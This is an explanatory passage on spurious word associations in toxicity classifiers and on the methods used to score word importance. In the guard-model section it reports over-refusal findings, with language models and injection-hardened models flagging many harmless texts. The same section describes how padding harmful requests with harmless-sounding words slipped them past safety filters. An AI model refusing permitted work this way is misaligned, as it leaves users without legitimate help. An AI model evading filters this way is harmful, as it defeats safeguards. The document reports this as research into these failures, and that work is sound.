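Deleting a word such as "gay" from the training comments may not stop a classifier from treating it as toxic. *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022) tested this with BERT on the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used. The original BERT classifier labelled every harmless template containing "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic, a false-positive rate of about 100%. Replacing about 50 identity terms with a blank throughout the training data did not reduce the rate for these two words. Across all the terms, the average rate rose slightly, from 7.3% to 7.7%.

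Their own method, D-BIAS, also blanks out words that often occur with an identity term. To find them, it computes the pointwise mutual information of two words x and y,

log[p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))],

where p(x, y) is the probability that both occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each one. The value is zero if the words are independent and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. D-BIAS rescales it to run from −1 to 1 and blanks out every word above a threshold. For "gay", the highest-scoring words included [slur]s, "sucks", "die", "racist" and "lesbian".

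This lowered the average false-positive rate on the templates to 1.8%. Panda and colleagues give the new rate for "gay" as 38% in one place and about 18% in another, but by either figure it fell by more than 60%. Blanking out 30% of all words at random did not produce a similar drop.

A classifier can treat "gay" as toxic even when it has never seen the word in a labelled comment. Panda and colleagues suggest that this comes from pretraining, when BERT learns to fill in missing words. Sometimes it has to predict "gay" from the words around it, and sometimes it uses "gay" to predict another word, so it links "gay" with the words that often accompany it. If fine-tuning then teaches BERT that those words are toxic, it treats "gay" as toxic too. A network that starts from random weights has no such links, and an earlier study by three of the same researchers and Ryan Steed reported that deleting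 the identity terms does work on such networks.

So the association with "gay" may be spread over many words, as a ridge penalty spreads weight over words that occur together, and removing one of them leaves the others in place. Another of the team's results is consistent with this. Blanking out the accompanying words only in comments that mentioned the identity term halved the average false-positive rate but did not solve the problem for "gay" and "homosexual". The classifier may have learned part of the association from comments that contain neither word. An importance score for "gay" would not reveal this, because it measures only that word.

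D-BIAS also hides real insults from the classifier, which could make it less likely to label any comment toxic. On real comments from the test set, the average false-positive rate for identity terms fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. Accuracy on the same groups also fell, from 90.7% to 89.8%, so the classifier must have missed more toxic comments.

### What comes from pretraining alone

Pretraining can also create associations without any labelled comments. In the model that Chew and colleagues used, "racist" was one of the nearest neighbours of "black" before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that their penalty cannot remove such associations, because it keeps the model close to its pretrained state.

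Researchers disagree about how much these inherited associations matter after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues found that biased associations in the fine-tuning data explained most of the differences in bias between finished classifiers, and that changing the bias of the pretrained model had little effect. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports, by contrast, that reducing bias before fine-tuning can also reduce it afterward. In that study, researchers trained a language model on one or more tasks with a method for reducing bias, then gave it a new output layer and fine-tuned it for other tasks, including toxicity detection, without further correction. D-BIAS suggests a way to reconcile the two findings. Pretraining may have less effect on whether a classifier treats a word as toxic than on which words it treats alike.

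A moderator can use a large language model without fine-tuning it, by asking it whether a comment is toxic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models this way. All of them wrongly flagged harmless comments more often when the comments contained offensive terms, but roughly half of the false positives from OpenAI's GPT-4o contained none. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, also flagged a comment with no offensive terms, "Yes you are."

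To find out what else might trigger the models, Wang and colleagues prompted three of them to describe who would write each comment, and where. The descriptions involved politics, debate and conspiracy theories more often for comments the models had wrongly flagged than for comments they had not flagged. Adding a few words that set the topic also changed the false-positive rate. The models can therefore associate toxicity with a topic rather than a particular word.

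These models are now old, but Yue and Vance (2026) found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, also flag too many harmless comments that contain "you".

It is hard to say how much of this comes from pretraining, since developers also train their models to avoid harmful content. A comparison in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) suggests that this later training matters a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, flagged 85% of harmless texts, while a version that had learned step-by-step reasoning from another model's answers flagged 17%. The second model also reasoned before it answered, which may explain part of the difference, but pretraining alone can't explain it.

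### Safety filters

Companies also use guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to detect harmful text, often in requests to a chatbot. These models learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up associations in the same way as the Jigsaw network. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard model. Much of the data is synthetic, and the harmless requests tend to be questions while the harmful ones tend to be commands. The five strongest signs of a harmless request were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

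The researchers then gave WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, meaningless lists of words that were typical of harmful requests. Both models generally rejected more of these lists as the lists got longer, but this did not happen with random words. Adding words typical of harmless requests to harmful ones got more of them past the filters. The researchers tried to cancel the effect by scoring a shuffled copy of each request, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning, and subtracting part of its score from the original request's score. For words typical of harmful requests, the full correction raised WildGuard's precision from 69.2% to 75.0%, but its recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3% because some of its correct decisions had relied on the same words.

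Adding harmless examples to the training data, which helped Dixon and colleagues, can also shift the problem elsewhere. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two ways of training language models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. A model trained with the first, StruQ, refused about 70% of harmless texts with words like "ignore" or "override", such as a manual's advice on how to ignore whitespace. The second, SecAlign, included harmless security documents in its training data. A model trained this way refused at most 7% of harmless texts with these words in general, but 45–65% of those that were also about security. It had learned to rely on two features, the words and the topic, instead of one, and still mistook harmless texts for attacks. The test used only 61 texts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

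Some recent filters wrongly flag far fewer harmless prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of such attacks. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while ShieldGemma and the study's own model flagged none. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard model that wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?"

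In these tests, the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear. Slurs that a group has reclaimed are harder to classify, since the same word can express pride or contempt depending on who is speaking and to whom. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs and had been judged by members of the communities concerned. None of the eight reliably agreed with those judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. For the models that could follow such instructions, adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the reasons they gave more than it changed their decisions.

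## How word importance is scored in a neural classifier

In a neural classifier, the effect of a word such as "you" depends on the rest of the comment, so the word has no single weight. Anyone computing an importance score must first decide what it should measure.

Suppose a comment consists of "you" and a slur, and a network gives the following outputs, before converting them into probabilities.

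| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| "You" | 0 |
| [slur] | 2 |
| "You" and [slur] | 3 |

"You" adds nothing to the classifier's output by itself. Two points clearly come from the slur, and a third appears only when both words are present. The methods below differ in how they assign that third point.

### Deleting the word

The most direct method, occlusion, is to delete a word, run the classifier again and see how far the output falls:

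score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i),

where f(x) is the output for comment x. Deleting "you" lowers the output from 3 to 2, so "you" scores 1. Deleting the slur lowers it from 3 to 0, so the slur scores 3. The scores add up to 4, although the output is only 3, because occlusion counts the shared point once for each word. The reverse happens when a comment contains two insults and either one is enough to trigger the classifier. Deleting one of them changes nothing, so both score zero.

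Scoring a comment of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, one on the full comment and one with each word removed. The main choice is what to put in the removed word's place. Some researchers just delete the word, and others insert a placeholder, such as the mask token used in pretraining BERT-type models. Either way, the classifier scores odd text, such as "thank" instead of "thank you".

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a relative version on sentences from film reviews. If L is the classifier's loss, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label, a word's score is

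(L without the word − L)/L,

averaged over all test examples that contain the word. (Their printed formula has the two losses the other way round, but their results fit this order.) In their bidirectional LSTM, "masterpiece" came first with a score of 104. Such large values are possible because L is close to zero when the classifier is almost certain of the right answer. In the other direction, the score can't fall below −1, so a few confident predictions can dominate the average.

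A negative score means the classifier does better without the word. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in a sentence that praised a film as the summer's smartest bonehead comedy. In a toxicity classifier, "you" would get a negative score in a harmless comment if it pushed the output towards "toxic".

### Gradients

The gradient of f with respect to xᵢ, the embedding of word i, lists, for each number in the embedding, how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the calculation that training also uses, gives the gradients for every word at once, so gradients take much less computation than occlusion.

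*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual ways to turn this list into a single score. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. Neither can be negative, so they show how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word raises or lowers it. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds the products, which gives a score with a sign. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight, so this score is exactly what the word adds to the sum.

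Computing gradients for the example requires outputs for points between the four texts, which a network can produce because it computes with continuous numbers. Let a be the amount of "you" and b the amount of the slur, each from 0 to 1. A simple formula that fits the table is f = 2b + ab. At a = b = 1, the gradient is b = 1 for "you" and 2 + a = 3 for the slur. Since both inputs are 1, gradient times input also gives 1 and 3, the same scores as occlusion.

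Gradients measure only the effect of very small changes to the input, so they can miss a word's importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a gradient-based score of zero, even though the output would drop to 0 if x were 0. A comment full of insults may put a toxicity classifier in a similar flat region, where a small change to any one word has almost no effect on the output.

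Researchers also choose whether to take the gradient of the sum z or of the probability p. The gradient of p equals the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. This factor is the same for every word in a comment, so it doesn't affect how the words rank within that comment. But in an average over many comments, it gives very little weight to comments the classifier is sure about.

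### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here xᵢ is a single number in the input, so a word's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), and if they don't, m is too small.

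In the example, the path runs from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1. The gradient for "you" rises steadily from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5, and the gradient for the slur rises from 2 to 3, averaging 2.5. These averages are the words' scores, and they add up to 3.

The result depends on the network's outputs at points between the four texts. The formula f = 2b + a²b fits the table just as well, but integrated gradients then give "you" 0.67 and the slur 2.33. These intermediate points don't correspond to any comment, so the word can get different scores in two networks that have the same output for every possible comment but differ at these points.

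The baseline is the most important setting. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Other common choices are the embeddings of the mask token and the unknown-word token. The classifier's output for the baseline should be close to zero. If it is 0.3, the scores account only for the difference between 0.3 and the output for the comment.

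Integrated gradients can reveal unwanted associations. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a network that predicts the type of answer a question needs, and found that the network used the word "charles" as evidence of a yes/no question.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the classifier around one comment with a small linear model. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial service whose network is secret. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

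1. Make N altered copies of the comment by removing random words.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original comment and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Select K words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and fit a weighted linear regression to those words. The coefficients are the scores.

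In one of their timing examples, N was 5,000. With fewer copies, two runs on the same comment can give noticeably different scores.

The two-word example has only four possible copies. If they all have the same weight, the regression gives "you" a score of 0.5 and the slur 2.5, with a constant of −0.25. If the full comment has a weight of 1, each one-word copy 0.5 and the empty copy 0.1, the scores are 0.8 and 2.8. LIME's scores get closer to the occlusion scores of 1 and 3 as more weight goes to copies that resemble the original. Changing σ can therefore change how important "you" looks even though the classifier stays the same.

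Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on an SVM that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The SVM relied partly on the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a comment, the calculation starts with no words and adds them one at a time, measuring how much each addition changes the classifier's output. A word's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders of the words.

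The two words in the example can be added in two orders. If "you" comes first, it adds 0 to the output, and the slur then adds 3. If the slur comes first, it adds 2, and "you" then adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for "you" and 2.5 for the slur, which add up to 3.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, whose version is called SHAP, give the general formula for word i in a comment of n words:

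φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of word orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that give each word one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole output, absent words score zero, and if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall. Occlusion lacks the first property, as the two-word example shows.

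The drawback is the cost. A comment of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so software has to estimate the values. One way is to sample random orders. Another is Kernel SHAP, a regression like LIME's in which a copy that keeps s of the n words has the weight

(n − 1)/[C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Lundberg and Lee proved that, when it uses all the subsets, this regression gives exactly the Shapley values.

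SHAP also needs a rule for absent features. It usually fills them in with values from other data, though researchers disagree about whether those values should be consistent with the features that remain. If a linear model's features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the invented data set of 1,000 comments, 35% contained "you". If "you" has a weight of 0.93, it scores 0.60 in a comment that contains it and −0.33 in one that does not. These scores compare a comment with an average one, whereas the two-word example used an empty comment.

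Shapley values and integrated gradients agreed in the example, but they can differ. Consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit because only x₁ limits the result, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

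### One comment, several scores

The next table collects the scores for the two-word comment. The gradient methods use the formula f = 2b + ab.

| Method | "You" | [slur] | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| LIME, closer copies count more | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| LIME, all copies count equally | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
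| Shapley values | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The occlusion score, 1, is how far the output would fall if "you" were left out. The Shapley value, 0.5, is the share "you" gets when the output is divided among the words without counting anything twice.

None of the scores shows whether the network would wrongly rate "thank you" as more toxic. A second network that always adds 0.5 for "you" and 2.5 for the slur would have the same Shapley values in this comment as the first. But the second network adds 0.5 to every polite comment that contains "you", while the first adds nothing. Telling the two apart requires scores from comments without the slur.

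On real classifiers, the disagreement can be much larger. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which "eastwood" scores highest of all the words by the L2 norm of the gradient, near the middle by integrated gradients, and lowest by both LIME and gradient times input. This may be partly because the L2 norm has no sign, so a word that counts strongly against the prediction can still rank first. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They attribute such disagreements to choices that researchers often leave unstated, such as the baseline and the meaning of "absent", and want every study to report these choices.

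### Attention weights

BERT-type models and some LSTMs compute attention weights, which determine how much information the network takes from each word at a given step. Since the network already computes these weights, they are convenient candidates for importance scores. Li and colleagues consider attention an important way to explain networks, at least for tasks such as translation, where words in the input correspond to words in the output.

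Sundararajan and colleagues object that attention is only one way a word can affect the output. In an LSTM, information also travels through the memory cell and the recurrent state. Bastings and colleagues, citing earlier work, also consider attention a weak guide to predictions. Attention weights are never negative, so a high weight on "you" doesn't show whether the word makes a comment look more or less toxic.

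### From single comments to a word list

To find out what a classifier has learned in general, researchers compute local scores for many comments and combine them into a ranking of words. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that adding up a word's scores favours common words, because small errors accumulate until even "the" may rank high. They add that averaging the scores favours rare words, including those that occur only once and happened to matter in that comment.

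Suppose "you" occurs 10,000 times with an average score of 0.01, a slur occurs 20 times with an average of 2, and a misspelt name occurs once with a score of 2.5. The sums are 100 for "you", 40 for the slur and 2.5 for the name. The averages rank the three words in the opposite order. If the LSTM scores in the 2020 study were sums, "you" could have matched a slur just by being common.

Mor and colleagues developed a compromise for a method called Anchor. A word is an anchor if the classifier usually keeps its decision when a language model replaces other words at random but leaves this one in place. Their global score for a word is

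(1/α) × (its share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (its share of all non-anchors),

where α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. If α is 0.5, a common word that makes up 3% of the anchors and 6% of the non-anchors scores zero. A slur that makes up 1% of the anchors and none of the non-anchors scores 2%.

A simpler remedy is to average the scores but leave out words that occur fewer than, say, 50 times. This removes the misspelt name. It may also remove rare slurs and the names of small social groups, the identity terms that the classifier has probably seen in the fewest harmless examples.

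Even for a common word, an average score can hide large differences between comments. In the invented data set, 80 of the 350 comments with "you" also contain the slur. If "you" has an occlusion score of 1 in those 80 and 0 in the other 270, its average is 0.23, which looks like a weak effect in every comment.

Averaging signed scores can hide a word's influence. If "you" raises the output by 0.5 in half of the comments and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, its average is zero and it drops off the list of important words. Averaging absolute values gives 0.5 and keeps the word on the list, but doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the output. "Gay" could therefore get the same score in a classifier that treats it as toxic and in one that treats it as a sign of harmlessness.

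BERT-type models split rare words into pieces and score each piece separately, so the analyst must also choose how to combine the scores. If the two pieces of a slur score 1.5 and 0.5, the word scores 2 by addition, 1 by averaging and 1.5 if only the higher score counts. Averaging can therefore lower a rare slur's score towards that of "you", which is common enough to stay in one piece. If a list leaves the pieces separate, a fragment that several words share gets a mixture of their scores.

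### A "debiased" classifier that overcorrected

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, combined local scores with a change to the network itself. The last layer of a BERT classifier is linear. It gives a weight to each of several hundred features that the earlier layers compute, too many for a person to inspect. They kept the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer with the elastic net, whose penalty is

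λ[(1 − α)/2 × (sum of squared weights) + α × (sum of absolute weights)].

Penalizing the absolute values of the weights drives most of them to exactly zero. The selected model had the fewest features of all the resulting models whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

One of the classifiers, Toxic-BERT, was already known to treat identity terms as toxic. On a test set in which half the comments were toxic, its accuracy was 83.3% with the original last layer and 82.5% with the sparse one. When only the five features with the largest weights were kept, the original layer's accuracy fell to 55.4%, not much better than guessing, while the sparse layer's was 82.3%. Inspecting the original layer's top features would therefore have been a poor way to learn how the classifier works.

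Wong and colleagues ran LIME on each feature's value, instead of the toxicity score, to see what the feature responds to. They averaged each word's scores over the validation set and put the 30 highest-scoring words in a word cloud. Identity terms made up 27% of the words in the clouds for Toxic-BERT's toxic features, but only 7.5% in the clouds for the ten most heavily weighted features of the original layer.

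They then examined Debiased-BERT, which its developers had trained to avoid this bias. Identity terms no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words in the clouds for features that indicate a harmless comment. The classifier still relied on these terms, now as evidence that a comment was harmless.

As a check, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that Debiased-BERT with the sparse layer had labelled correctly. This changed the label to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. The original layer labelled 62.2% of the same altered sentences non-toxic, though it may have already labelled some of them non-toxic before the change. In the three printed examples, the scores started at only 0.51 or 0.52 and fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, so a small drop was enough to change the label. Adding a neutral word in the same place would show how much of the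 effect comes from "christianity" itself. Even so, the word clouds and the altered sentences both suggest that the classifier associates "christianity" with non-toxic text. A test that looked only for false alarms on identity terms would have missed this problem.

### Scores on a classifier's mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients on the mistakes of a RoBERTa classifier. They trained it on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 4,000. The classifier was right 94% of the time, but one that never flags anything would have been right 92% of the time. It caught 196 toxic comments, missed 120 and flagged 118 harmless ones.

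In their examples, SHAP concentrated on a few explicit words, which made sense for a comment full of insults. In a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton and the "deplorable masses", which the classifier had wrongly flagged, SHAP highlighted individual loaded words. Integrated gradients spread importance across more words and were harder to interpret. In one harmless comment, they gave the word "to" the third-highest score.

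Toxic comments that the classifier missed had weak scores spread over many words. Dhara and Sheth attribute this to subtle or implicit toxicity, but the way the scores are calculated may explain part of it. In both methods, the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output and a reference value. When the classifier misses a toxic comment, its toxicity output is low, so this difference is usually small.

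The comparison between SHAP and integrated gradients is weak evidence because Dhara and Sheth print only a few examples, with different comments for each method. They also don't report the baseline or the number of steps for integrated gradients, either of which could affect how widely the scores are spread.

### How OpenAI looked for over-weighted words

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a method related to occlusion to check whether the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service was relying on the right words. They were concerned, among other things, that it might label the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. They suspected the problem came from the training data, in which 17 of the 21 examples with this phrase were hateful or otherwise undesired.

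They applied input reduction to the training examples, removing tokens (words or word pieces) one at a time until the classifier's score dropped below 0.8. This shrank the average example from 722 characters to 16. By comparing the remaining tokens with keyword lists and other companies' classifiers, they estimated that about 97% were truly unsafe. They checked the other 3% by hand and found that some scores depended on full stops, that the classifier seemed to have memorised some long examples, and that it handled misspellings badly.

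Input reduction finds words that are enough to trigger a classifier, not every word that affects its score. In the two-word example, it would remove "you" first, because that lowers the score by only one point, and keep the slur. "You" would never appear among the remaining words, however many comments it pushed towards "toxic". Markov and colleagues report that co-workers found two other faults by trying to trick the classifier by hand. The classifier gave high hate scores to text that contained "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets, and it reacted to "black" even in a sentence about cats.

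## When a word's association with toxicity counts as spurious

Few people would defend a classifier that rates text as more hateful because it contains "#", but it is harder to decide whether the word "you" should affect the rating. An importance score can show that a classifier relies on a word, but not whether it should. Researchers also define spurious associations in several incompatible ways.

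A recent automated search for spurious features shows how much the definition matters. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model unlabeled comments from Civil Comments and had it propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment. They kept patterns whose association with the label was statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another. The final ten include religious words, words for sexual orientation and frequent use of "you", but also derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid".

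Ravuru and Srivastava then had a language model rewrite comments without these patterns. BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell by about 40 percentage points for "you", 49 for sexual orientation and 67 for derogatory terms, so by this measure the classifier's worst fault is its reliance on words like "idiot". These figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect, because a rewrite also removed any other listed patterns in the comment.

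That odd result follows from their definition, under which a feature is spurious if the label is more or less common among comments with the feature than among comments in general. Every useful feature meets this condition. Ravuru and Srivastava don't follow this definition themselves. They write that words such as "excellent" in film reviews correlate with the label because "they are what the task measures". The same is surely true of "idiot" in a toxicity dataset.

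### Treating every single-word correlation as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend an equally broad definition on principle in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label on its own, so every correlation between a word and the label is spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually expresses praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine.

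To find such correlations, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word carries no information. The result is the distance between p̂ and p₀ in standard errors.

Gardner and colleagues set p₀ by assuming that all labels are equally likely, which doesn't suit toxicity data. In the invented set of 1,000 comments, 26% of those with "you" are toxic. With p₀ = 0.5, "you" would get a z of −9.0 and look like a strong sign of civility. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the argument works just as well if a word only has to be independent of the label. The natural p₀ is then the overall share of toxic comments, 17%, which gives

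z = (0.26 − 0.17)/√(0.17 × 0.83/350) = 4.5.

The slur has a z of 16.8, with 80 toxic comments out of 100. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "gay" has a z of about 41, with roughly 370 toxic comments out of 640.

Among thousands of words, a few will get a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by the size of the vocabulary, 28,000 words in their main dataset, which puts the cutoff at about 5. "You" falls just below it, at 4.5. With four times as many comments in the same proportions, its z would double to 9.0, well above the cutoff, although the association would be no stronger.

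Pointwise mutual information, which here is log(p̂/p₀), doesn't depend on n. It is 0.42 for "you" and 1.55 for the slur in a dataset of any size. Ranking by mutual information therefore tends to put very common words with a modest association, such as "you", far down the list.

### Why larger datasets contain more of these correlations

Gardner and colleagues also explain where such correlations come from, using a simple model of how people collect data. Suppose a word is equally common with both labels in the language at large. Someone collecting examples draws one at random, but if it combines the word with label 0, they discard it with probability r and draw again. For every example with the word and label 1, only 1 − r examples with label 0 survive, so the share with label 1 is

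1/(1 + (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. The expected z is only 1.7 after 1,000 occurrences and reaches 5 after about 9,000. It grows with the square root of n, so common words reach the cutoff first. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not remove it. The model is meant to approximate the result of many kinds of bias, not to describe how people think.

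Their main dataset, SNLI, fits this account. It consists of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words passed the cutoff, including "for", "to" and "there", but far fewer did in a random sample of about a quarter of the data.

Since a large enough dataset can make a trivial difference statistically significant, it matters whether classifiers pick up these weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving single words as input to a BERT-type model trained on SNLI. For each label, the model's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the 50 words with the highest z than on the 50 with the lowest. Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

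By Gardner and colleagues' definition, "you", "gay" and the slur are all spurious. Even the slur counts, because people can quote it or object to it. The definition is a fair warning against letting any one word decide the label, but it gives a developer no reason to correct the weight on "gay" before the weight on the slur. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether machines understand language. They accept that using "amazing" is sensible if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, and most moderation services have a goal of that kind.

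### Two narrower definitions and the cost of balancing

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) discusses this "every-word" definition along with two others that researchers use. Some call a correlation spurious if there is no apparent reason for it. By that definition, the association of "gay" with toxicity is spurious and the slur's is not. Whether the association of "you" is spurious depends on whether one can think of a reason for it, and Schwartz and Stanovsky consider the criterion somewhat subjective. Others call a correlation spurious if it doesn't carry over to new settings. There is some evidence that the association of "you" does carry over, because the word was a sign of toxicity both on Wikipedia's discussion pages and in comments on news sites.

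They also doubt that developers should try to remove every correlation by balancing the data. Suppose a training set has four examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. The set is balanced because each word appears once with each label. A model can still memorise the four pairs, get "not very good" wrong and have to guess the label of "good" on its own. Balancing pairs of words as well would require adding "very good" with a negative label, and so on, until there was nothing left to learn.

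Even if data can be balanced to the right degree, Schwartz and Stanovsky are not sure that it should be. People rarely spell out the full context, so a reader needs a default interpretation. A moderator who sees only "you idiot" will reasonably take it as an insult, although it could be a joke between friends. A classifier trained on data with as many friendly uses of the phrase as hostile ones would have no such default. Schwartz and Stanovsky would also like models to abstain or ask for more context when a text is unclear.

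### Pizza, sushi and changes that matter

Eisenstein objects that the every-word definition treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike. If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both words will correlate with positive reviews. But other reviewers may well dislike pizza, while hardly anyone uses "amazing" as a negative word. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it.

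He makes this precise with a toy grammar. Each sentence has three parts: a food, a linking phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and a description such as "delicious". The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase and the description. The grammar first chooses a food and a sentiment together, with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

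If α is 0.6, 40% of all sentences are positive ones about pizza and 10% are negative ones about pizza, so a sentence containing "pizza" is positive 80% of the time. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment, a property Eisenstein calls counterfactual invariance. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α would be negative, and a classifier that had learned to rely on "pizza" would do worse than one that ignored it.

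The grammar then generates the wording. With probability β₊, a positive sentence has "was" and a good description; otherwise it has "wasn't" and a bad one ("wasn't disappointing"). With probability β₋, a negative sentence has "was" and a bad description; otherwise it has "wasn't" and a good one. If both probabilities are 0.9, then 90% of the sentences with a good description are positive. The linking phrase and the description each carry no information about sentiment on their own only if both probabilities are exactly 0.5. Even then, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" reverses the sentiment, so a word can have a z of zero and still affect the sentiment of every sentence it appears in.

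A word can predict the label without affecting it, and the reverse is also possible. Word counts don't show why a word correlates with a label, so someone has to know which changes to a text should change its label. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without this domain knowledge.

The association between "gay" and toxicity is usually spurious, like one between "pizza" and positive sentiment, because "I am a gay man" is as harmless as "I am a tall man". A slur's association with toxicity is genuine, like that of "delicious" with positive sentiment. "You" may be closer to "wasn't", which has no sentiment of its own but changes the effect of another word. Eisenstein acknowledges that neither independence nor counterfactual invariance distinguishes a linking phrase such as "wasn't" from a description such as "delicious".

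### Necessary words and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to describe words like "wasn't". They borrow two quantities from the study of causation. For a word and the toxic label, these are:

- Probability of necessity (PN): among toxic comments that contain the word, the probability that replacing it would make the comment non-toxic.
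- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among non-toxic comments that lack the word, the probability that putting it in would make the comment toxic.

The replacement is a random word that fits the sentence. Both probabilities are defined for a single text and then averaged over all texts of the relevant kind.

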